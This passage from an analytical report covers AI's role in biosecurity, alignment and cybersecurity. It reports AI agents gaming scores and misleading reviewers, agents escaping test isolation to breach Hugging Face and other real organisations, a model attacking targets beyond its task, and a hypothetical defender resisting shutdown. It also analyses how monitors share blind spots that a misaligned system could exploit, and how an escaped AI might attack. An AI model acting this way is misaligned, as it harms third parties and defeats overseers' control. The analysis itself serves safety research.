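A repaired screening tool helps only if DNA companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most screening as voluntary and unevenly applied. At the time, the United States required it only for federally funded research. Microsoft supports S. 3741, a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory and set up ways to check and enforce compliance.

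Some laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop machine, so no outside company sees the order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that these machines have built-in screening that users can't easily disable. Governments that run secret weapons programmes could presumably avoid commercial suppliers too. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom Ticong cites, warns that focusing on software flaws may distract from the larger danger of such programmes.

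AI can help more with checking customers. Malicious orders are so rare that nearly all flagged orders are legitimate. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software flags one harmless order in a hundred. Staff would have to review about 10,000 harmless orders for every malicious one.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* tested whether AI models could gather the information that staff need for customer checks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, met 89.8 per cent of the criteria on average, against 79.7 per cent for human screeners. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers put much more effort into refining the models' instructions than into training the people. The simulated customers also had research backgrounds that anyone could verify, so the test can't show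 how well AI would catch a skilled liar. But the results support a trial inside a DNA company, with staff still making the decision.

### Detecting an outbreak

If screening fails, the next defence is to detect the disease early. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can read the genetic material in patients' samples or in sewage. AI can search the results for unexpected sequences and combine weak signals from many places. It can also help design the tests. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent from a sample, which makes the agent easier to detect.

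Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, officials who detect an outbreak 12 days earlier face an eighth as many cases. AI can help by analysing the data, but people still have to collect the sewage, run the sequencing machines and confirm an alarm in a laboratory, and officials then have to act on it. Officials will respond more slowly if the system raises too many false alarms, even if it analyses the data quickly.

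### From vaccine design to vaccination

Designing a new vaccine may take only a small part of the time needed to get it authorised, as Covid-19 showed. Moderna and US government scientists settled on their vaccine's design in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. If an AI system had designed the same vaccine instantly, it would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

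Human designers had a head start in that example because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. For a less familiar pathogen, AI could help far more by suggesting a vaccine where researchers have no good starting point, or by choosing a candidate more likely to pass its trials, since a failed candidate can cause months of delay. AI can also help with treatments. Some groups have already designed proteins that bind to influenza viruses or to the virus that causes Covid-19, but a protein that binds to a virus in a laboratory still needs much more development and testing before it can become a drug.

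**Trials** are much harder to speed up. Moderna's vaccine needed two doses four weeks apart. To compare it with a placebo, researchers then had to wait for enough of the main trial's 30,000 volunteers to catch the disease. AI can help researchers choose places where infections are likely, recruit volunteers and analyse results, but it can't make the immune system respond faster or reveal a side effect before it occurs. Regulators could accept weaker evidence in an emergency, but healthy people have good reason to want strong evidence about a vaccine, especially if they have never heard of the company or the AI system that designed it.

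**Manufacturing** needs factories, trained staff, raw materials, vials and often cold storage. Software can schedule production and catch faults sooner, but it can't make up for a missing factory. The United States saved time in 2020 by paying companies to make vaccines before the trials had finished, knowing it might have to throw the doses away. Distribution depends on clinics and on public trust, because people can refuse a vaccine.

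### Masks and clean air

Protective equipment and clean air can help from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitting respirator, a mask that seals against the face, filters particles out of the air whether or not AI helped design the virus they carry. Ventilation and air filters reduce how much of the pathogen people breathe in, and some kinds of ultraviolet light can inactivate it in the air.

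Masks and filters are the closest biological equivalent of a physical barrier in computer security. An engineered change that helps a virus escape a vaccine doesn't help it get through a filter. But masks and filters do little against a disease that spreads through food or water, and people take masks off to eat and sleep.

AI can contribute only modestly here, perhaps by finding better filter materials or deciding which buildings to improve first. The main need is to buy equipment in advance. Hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020 even though manufacturers knew how to make them. Reusable respirators would ease that problem, since a nurse can wear the same one for months, but somebody has to pay for a stockpile that may sit unused for years. Better ventilation is easier to justify because it also reduces ordinary infections.

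### Restricted life-science models

Filters that stop a model from answering dangerous biology questions can also obstruct people who design vaccines. OpenAI has responded with a form of differential access. In April 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research that only approved organisations can use. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind* lists Moderna, Amgen and the Allen Institute among the first partners. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate health research and had strong governance and security. The first customers were in the United States, but OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

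OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a later version, says the company trained GPT-5.5 further in the life sciences and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The main safeguard is therefore control over who uses the model and how. A stolen account could do more lasting harm in biology than in computer security, because nobody could protect a population from a biological attack as quickly as they could patch software. That is a good reason to vet users of biology models at least as strictly as users of cyber models.

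US government policy currently gives biological threats less attention than cyber threats. The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release, and cyber capability is the trigger (R&D World, 2026). The order would apparently not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

OpenAI also gives selected developers working on defense free access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching their tools, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists the intended uses as early warning, diagnostics and vaccine development. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets similar goals and adds a better coordinated response to crises.

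The evidence that the model can achieve this is still indirect. Knowledge Hub Media reports that GPT-Rosalind scored above the 95th percentile of human experts on a prediction task involving RNA, the kind of molecule in Moderna's vaccine. The test used unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The result is impressive if it holds up, but it concerns design, which was the quickest part of making the Covid-19 vaccine.

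### Whether biological defence needs frontier AI

Many of the most useful measures need little or no AI. Respirators, air filters, vaccine factories and trial networks need money and years of preparation. Compulsory DNA screening needs a law and people to enforce it.

The AI that has clearly helped was often not frontier AI. The Microsoft team tested the screening software with open-source design tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outperformed human screeners at customer checks, was well behind the best models by the time the results came out in July 2026. A DNA company could improve its checks considerably with a model that is no longer dangerous enough to restrict.

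Defenders have a stronger case for using the most advanced AI when they have to understand something new. To recognise a dangerous protein that resembles nothing in nature, screening software would have to predict what the protein does. Designing a treatment for an unfamiliar pathogen is a similar problem. In both cases, attackers' design tools partly determine how good defenders' tools must be. However, the most important system may be a specialised model of proteins or genomes, which a general-purpose model such as GPT-Rosalind would make easier to use.

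Public money will probably do more good in the slower parts of the chain than in AI design tools, which drug companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for. These companies have much less reason to keep a factory on standby or stockpile respirators for an attack that may never come, so governments will have to pay for most of that.

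## Using AI against misaligned AI

Unlike a respirator or a software patch, an AI defender might develop goals of its own. If the threat is a system that has escaped human control, the most capable defender available may be a similar system with the same faults.

In 2023, Bengio recommended using superhuman AI to defend against misaligned AI, but he warned that the defenders could also go rogue, either because their operators lost control of them or because an operator seized control and misused them. Nobody knows how to build an AI system that is certain to stay aligned, and he thought that even a slight misalignment could produce dangerous goals. For example, staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a slightly misaligned defender might resist being turned off.

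According to TNW, AISI found in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's skill at computer security also makes it an obvious candidate for defensive work.

People could use AI to repair faults in other models before release, monitor models in use for harmful behavior, or fight a misaligned system that has already escaped. There is good evidence that AI can repair some well-known faults, limited evidence that it can detect harmful behavior, and hardly any evidence about whether it can fight an escaped system.

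### Repairing models before release

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have built several AI agents that do alignment research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias in language models. The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

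Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported a broader test in August 2026. The team chose ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, and paired each with a small open-weight model to repair. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It could then read its own score and the other agents' results before trying again.

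The team took precautions against false success. The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the small model to copy a better-behaved large one. The team rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. It also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

A method scored 0 per cent if it did no better than the untrained model and 100 per cent if it achieved a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the agents scored between 26 and 96 per cent, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the result on the hidden test. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

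For seven of the faults, the team also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to propose methods. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas many times after seeing their scores, while the researchers could not. This was a serious handicap because a method scored zero unless it improved results on every one of the three to five tests for a fault. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it.

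One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans closing 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one. The agents' main advantage is probably that they can make repeated attempts cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers cost $150 an hour.

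The study is good evidence that AI can reduce faults people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or very rare faults have no test for an agent to improve against. Faults that appear only after days of work would take much longer to test than the ones in this study.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could mislead people even if no agent sabotages it. Many questions in this research have no clear right answer. For example, somebody has to judge whether an honesty test helps predict how a more powerful model will behave in use. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

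Suppose agents produce ten papers, each suggesting that the next model is safe, and all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. A developer who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because an error in that assumption would undermine all of them. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment the developer may release a dangerous model before that happens.

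In a test closer to what a developer would want, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit, so the result probably overstates how well the repair worked.

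In April, Bengio had asked companies not to let an untrusted AI design its successor. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that current models probably know when people are testing them and may only be pretending to be honest. The Sonnet experiment was a cautious version of what he fears, because Sonnet could only write training data, and 2,400 examples are few enough for people to read. But readers might not notice what the examples teach in combination, and checking will get harder as AI does more of the work.

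### Detecting harmful conduct

The same study offers some evidence on detection, because some of the research agents cheated. After each run, an AI monitor checked the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a test, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

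Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, because there was no independent count. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but accepts that future models might not. I am less confident, because the cheating agents and the final reviewer were the same model. If Opus 4.8 tends to treat some kind of cheating as harmless, it will probably excuse that cheating when it reviews.

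### How two checkers can share a blind spot

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent (10% × 10%). If they share exactly the same blind spot, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and together they still miss 10 per cent.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If both checkers miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ* (0 for independent mistakes, 1 for identical ones), then:

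*chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among models that judged which of two answers was better. With their figures in the formula and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the results are:

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Harmful actions both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
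| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 16 |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 60 |
| Identical blind spots | 1 | 100 |

These numbers only illustrate the effect. Judging answers is different from detecting sabotage, and the small open-weight models were wrong far more often than one time in ten.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Across all six frontier models in the study, pairs from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google models (0.40). However, an earlier and much larger study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that models with the same developer or underlying design made more similar mistakes. It also found that more accurate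 models resembled each other, whoever had built them. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance.

Adding more checkers doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Hard questions explained only a small part of this overlap.

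One likely cause of these shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found strongly correlated forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also suggests similar training on human ratings and similar internal designs as causes. None of these studies establishes how much each cause contributes. The problem may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second AI checker would then become less useful while people relied more on AI checkers.

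*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Hossain et al., 2026) points out that comparing the checkers' answers won't reveal a mistake they all make, and recommends testing them on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A company could do this by planting known harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many get past all the checkers. That would expose only the blind spots somebody had thought to test. A capable misaligned system might also look for actions that every checker misses and use only those, in which case a low average miss rate would offer little protection.

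### Fighting a system that has escaped

There is very little evidence on whether AI could defeat a misaligned system that has already escaped. Nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system onto the internet to test this, and AISI's Zero Energy network had no AI defender. Using AI to reconstruct the Hugging Face breach was useful, but it falls far short of stopping a system that keeps copying itself to new computers.

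Bengio gives two reasons to doubt that well-behaved AIs would win by outnumbering rogue ones, as some people expect. A well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and a rogue system could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which a system could prepare in secret and release all at once. Human attackers have some reason to hold back, since the disease might spread to their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would have no such reason. Thousands of friendly AIs wouldn't help much if people still had to wait for factories to make a vaccine.

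An escaped AI system needs computers and electricity, so the companies that rent out computing power could agree in advance how to identify its copies and shut them down. AI could help search their records. Preparations like this, which don't pit one AI against another, may be the most useful. Such an agreement would work best against a system that needs large, specialised machines, and much less well against one that could run on ordinary computers in many countries.

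### Scientist AI

Bengio's main proposal is to build a defender with no goals. He founded the non-profit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true but would not choose actions. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares this system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

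1. Software converts text into statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system can then learn that people say they want power without adopting that aim.
2. Developers train a predictor to estimate probabilities from this fixed body of evidence. They never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, so training gives it no reason to influence events.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, uses the predictions. When another AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the code blocks the action if the risk is too high.

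The paper then argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. According to the paper, such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and training doesn't push towards them. As an invented example, if a disaster required 20 wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, its probability would be 1 in 10²⁰.

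That simplified example depends mainly on errors being independent, as did the example of the two checkers. The actual proof doesn't need every error to be independent, but it assumes that training won't happen to favour dangerous predictors. It also measures safety relative to what the evidence supports. If the training data contain too little about some hazard, an honest predictor may underestimate it, and other models trained on similar data may do the same. Honesty would remove one reason for a checker to fail, but the checker might still miss the same hazards as other models.

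LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. It specifies what the software in the first step must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), said more research was needed on whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an AI that hides its goals.

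There are also practical objections. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that companies want AI agents that do things, and that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a full frontier-scale model would need billions. Bengio replied that the predictor could first serve as a guardrail for existing agents, and that much of today's training technology would carry over. Later, developers could turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He believes similar guarantees would apply, but LawZero still describes agents as a subject of current research. Scientist AI is a promising design for a checker and has a serious theoretical argument behind it, but it has not yet been demonstrated at frontier scale.

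### Narrow tools and several defenders

A simpler option is to give each defensive system one limited job, such as searching logs for copies of a known program or checking a mathematical proof. A tool that can't make plans or operate other software has far fewer ways to cause harm, even if it is faulty. Bengio noted in 2023 that an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses, so companies have less reason to build one. The main weakness of narrow tools is that they miss whatever lies outside their job, which makes them a good first choice against familiar attacks but a poor one against new kinds. A rogue system could try a route that none of them covers, and people would still have to combine their separate warnings.

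Using defenders from different developers has a benefit that the correlation figures don't capture. If someone steals control of one company's model, or its training goes badly wrong, another company's model may be unaffected. Using different developers' models is much less reliable against mistakes that all frontier models tend to make, though adding weaker models can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier ones, the amount of independent information roughly doubled. Even so, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. To detect misconduct, a company might do better to have people investigate whenever any one model raises an alarm than to take a vote, although this would produce more false alarms.

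Bengio wanted to apply the same idea to whole laboratories. If several had defensive AIs of about equal strength and one produced a rogue system, the others could resist it. Because no single laboratory could dominate the rest, this would also offer some protection against an operator who seizes control. Technical safety alone can't provide that protection, since a safe method could still be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", as Bengio told Fortune (2026).

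Bengio proposed that the laboratories share their progress so that they stay equal. But laboratories that share training methods and data may also share faults, and an attack that defeats one defender might then defeat them all. They could reduce this danger by training their defensive systems in different ways while still sharing warnings, test results and newly discovered attacks. Some laboratories would probably then fall behind, so they would have to accept being less equal in strength in order to have defenders that fail in different ways.

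## Dangerous work in the service of defence, and how it has gone wrong

Defenders can warn each other about a new kind of attack only after someone has discovered it. The surest way to find out what an AI system can do to a computer network is to let it attack one. In several such trials in 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

Any one of three features makes dangerous-capability work dangerous. The system may exercise the capability instead of just describing it. People may have reduced the protections that normally restrain the system. Or the work may produce something that would do harm if it got out.

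AISI's Zero Energy test had the first two features, because the models had no misuse safeguards and actually broke into a network, though a simulated one. The exploits that Mythos Preview wrote have the third, since they would still be dangerous if someone copied them and switched the model off. A multiple-choice virology exam has none of the three. Hugging Face's use of AI to investigate its own break-in also had none, because the model only sorted records of an attack that had ended.

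### What defenders learn, and the safer substitutes

To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and let it make many attempts. From the results, defenders learn roughly how long they have before attackers can do the same. The speed of progress surprised even AISI when two models solved its hardest test, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Models Crack ‘Hardest’ UK Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

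A written exam would be safer, but it can't show whether a model can carry out thirty steps in a row. Testing with the safeguards on is also safer, but it mostly measures the safeguards. Anthropic's ordinary filters stopped every simulated attack by Claude Opus 5.5, yet the model completed most of them under Red Team settings. A simulated network with no connection to the outside world is the best substitute for a real target. It is less realistic but still shows whether the model can plan and complete an attack.

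Researchers also write exploits to confirm flaws and judge their severity. A crash often confirms a flaw just as well and gives the maintainer enough to write a patch. Severity is harder to judge without an exploit, especially when several minor flaws combine into a serious one, as four did in Mythos Preview's browser exploit. That justifies some exploits, but not one for every flaw. The Linux kernel's maintainers, for example, need to know about all 948 flaws that OpenAI's researchers exploited, but probably don't need a finished exploit for each.

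Other researchers train a model to have a known fault. They might teach it to write sound code except when a certain word appears in the request, then ask colleagues who don't know the word to find the problem. Because the researchers planted the fault, they can count how often a detection method misses it, which nobody could do for the cheating agents in Anthropic's alignment study.

A small model is often good enough for this work and can do little damage if someone steals it. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, and a small model may be worse at concealing it. Researchers therefore have a reason to repeat the experiment on more capable models, where a mistake would matter more.

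Testing a defence requires an attack. Replaying a recorded one takes little effort and is fairly safe, but the recording can't change course when the defender blocks it, the way a capable attacker would. Some defences can be tested almost as well with a safe substitute. Microsoft's team could test DNA screening software without making any proteins, because the software only reads sequences. A security team that has to respond to an intruder needs a more realistic opponent, preferably on a sealed network.

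### The comparison with research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists have argued about similar work for years. By 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The researchers hoped to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out key details, then supported publication of revised papers. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for some research of this kind.

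Much of that argument applies to AI. Accidents happen even in well-run laboratories, and people outside bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. The benefit is disputed in both fields, because learning that an attack is possible helps only if somebody then improves a defence. Both kinds of research also produce hazardous knowledge, which nobody can take back after publication.

Software is harder to keep secure than a pathogen. A laboratory can count its vials and lock the freezer, but a thief can copy an exploit without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. A program can also copy itself to thousands of machines in minutes, whereas even a very contagious virus spreads more slowly because it depends on contact between people. However, an exploit is nearly useless once everyone has installed the patch, and no comparable repair exists for an engineered flu virus.

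The biggest difference is that the ferret virus researchers may have created a danger that would not otherwise have existed, whereas a software flaw is already there, and other developers may soon have models that can find it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes a recent example. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of the web. Another firm, Wiz, found them separately. When two friendly teams find the same flaws, it is reasonable to worry that a hostile team will find them too.

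This makes the case for dangerous-capability work stronger in software than in biology, but only for work that leads to repairs before others catch up. It doesn't justify stockpiling exploits that nobody is using to fix anything. It is also a convenient argument for any developer that wants to go ahead, since each can cite the others as its reason.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face break-in began as an OpenAI evaluation of how well its agents could carry out computer attacks. About 1,200 agents took part, and each was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them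 rather than steal the answers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test the company was running. OpenAI, METR and the safety research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August.

Both isolation and monitoring failed here. Agents that should have been isolated could reach each other and a real company, and nobody stopped them in time, despite the volume of messages. The agents also went far outside the scope of their task. They apparently wanted a better score, which is not reassuring because almost any evaluation could produce that motive.

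According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest problems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

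If a test is connected to the real internet by mistake, a model may attack a real organisation while doing just what its instructions seem to require. This is a configuration failure, not a case of a model ignoring its limits. Better alignment might not prevent it, since the model may have no way to tell that the target is real. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI's finding may have prompted other companies to review their records. If so, some of these breaches might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

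Meta and Google had cases too, in tests run by Irregular, the outside company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers are useful because they are less likely than developers to play down what a model can do. But when several developers rely on the same tester, one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them. A developer may also be slower to notice a problem on computers it doesn't run.

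AISI provides the only case with a clear count. In 122 runs, it recorded 19 actions that nobody had authorised the system to take. Such an action need not harm anyone, and on a sealed network it is a useful warning about how the model behaves. The same action could be a crime on a network connected to the outside.

Isolation matters so much in these cases because a model that exceeds its task does little damage if it can't reach real systems. The tests didn't need a real target, since testers can measure a model's ability to attack a network on a simulated one. The break-ins did teach people something about how agents behave in large groups, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

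### What AI companies discovered about cryptography

In autumn 2026, AI companies made discoveries that might weaken the mathematics protecting the internet. The danger was in the knowledge itself, not in a model breaking into anything. This makes the case the closest parallel to the bird flu papers.

Most secure websites rely on *RSA* or *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, although nobody has built one. So in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved replacements known as *post-quantum* cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations have only partly moved to the new methods.

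Concern about AI in this field grew in October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. None was known to threaten encryption, but The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers feared what further advances might bring. Two separate discoveries then became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

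**The lattice result** came from Anthropic, which published four papers on 30 November. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that unreleased Claude models found the results. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that the other three support the security of lattice methods.

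The attack is impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to three independent researchers in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It also doesn't affect RSA. The result still matters, because cryptographers trust a method partly because many clever people have tried and failed to weaken it. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in these lattice methods had fallen. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reports that the outside cryptographers who reviewed the work thought it reasonable to expect a better attack "in the near future". They still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older ones.

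Anthropic had shown drafts to those cryptographers and to the US government before publication. Word also spread among researchers after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in mid-November, and about two weeks of rumour followed, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. The reviewers accidentally made the rumours worse by calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group and putting up a web page that promised a "forthcoming statement".

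**The other discovery** is still secret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agencies mentioned several companies but did not explain what the companies had found.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed on 3 December that this was not the lattice result. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery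 from its American partner through classified channels.

The NSA had probably known for at least a couple of weeks by then. heise online's *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that before the rumours began the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict such research to separate teams that work closely with the agency. Cloudflare was also briefed before the details were public. On 1 December its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that companies would have to share such a result very carefully with "critical parties". A day later he confirmed that Cloudflare had been one of them, saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

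News of the discovery spread in roughly this order: the companies that made it, the US government, a few allies and important firms, and finally the public, who learned only that it existed. Nobody has said publicly which company made the discovery, or when.

### How serious the secret discovery is

On 3 December, the White House said that members of its AI task force and the companies had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (reported by CNA). That wording is consistent with a threat to a few systems now, or to many systems in a few years. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrased the assessment as saying the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger claim than the government's.

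Prince went much further than the officials. When asked which systems the discovery affected, he said people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. Unlike most of his critics, he had seen a briefing. But his company also sells security services, and by "assume" he may have been advising caution rather than describing what he had been told.

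The NSA's guidance is weak evidence for a milder reading. The agency suggested that a larger version of RSA might serve as a stopgap on systems that can't yet move to the new methods, which would be strange advice if it believed RSA was completely broken. But it might have kept familiar advice in place to avoid revealing what it knew.

Even the partial announcement did harm. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell by as much as 14 per cent after Prince's posts, and that the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in a day. Some cryptographers thought the danger was overstated. A vague warning also helps attackers a little, because anyone with a capable model can learn from it roughly where to look.

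Saying nothing would have had drawbacks too, because hardly anyone would have hurried to replace their cryptography if officials had kept quiet until everyone was ready. Replacing it takes years, so the 90 days that a software maker usually gets to write a patch would be of little use. US agencies have until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Cloudflare, which has been preparing since 2019, has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. Spies are also collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a new method can't protect a message that somebody has already copied.

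Publishing the details now, however, would help attackers immediately, while most defenders could only continue a change they already know they have to make. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify here than for a software flaw that a maintainer could fix within weeks. It will still need an end date, because independent cryptographers can't check the replacements properly without knowing what went wrong with the originals.

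### Whether to go on looking

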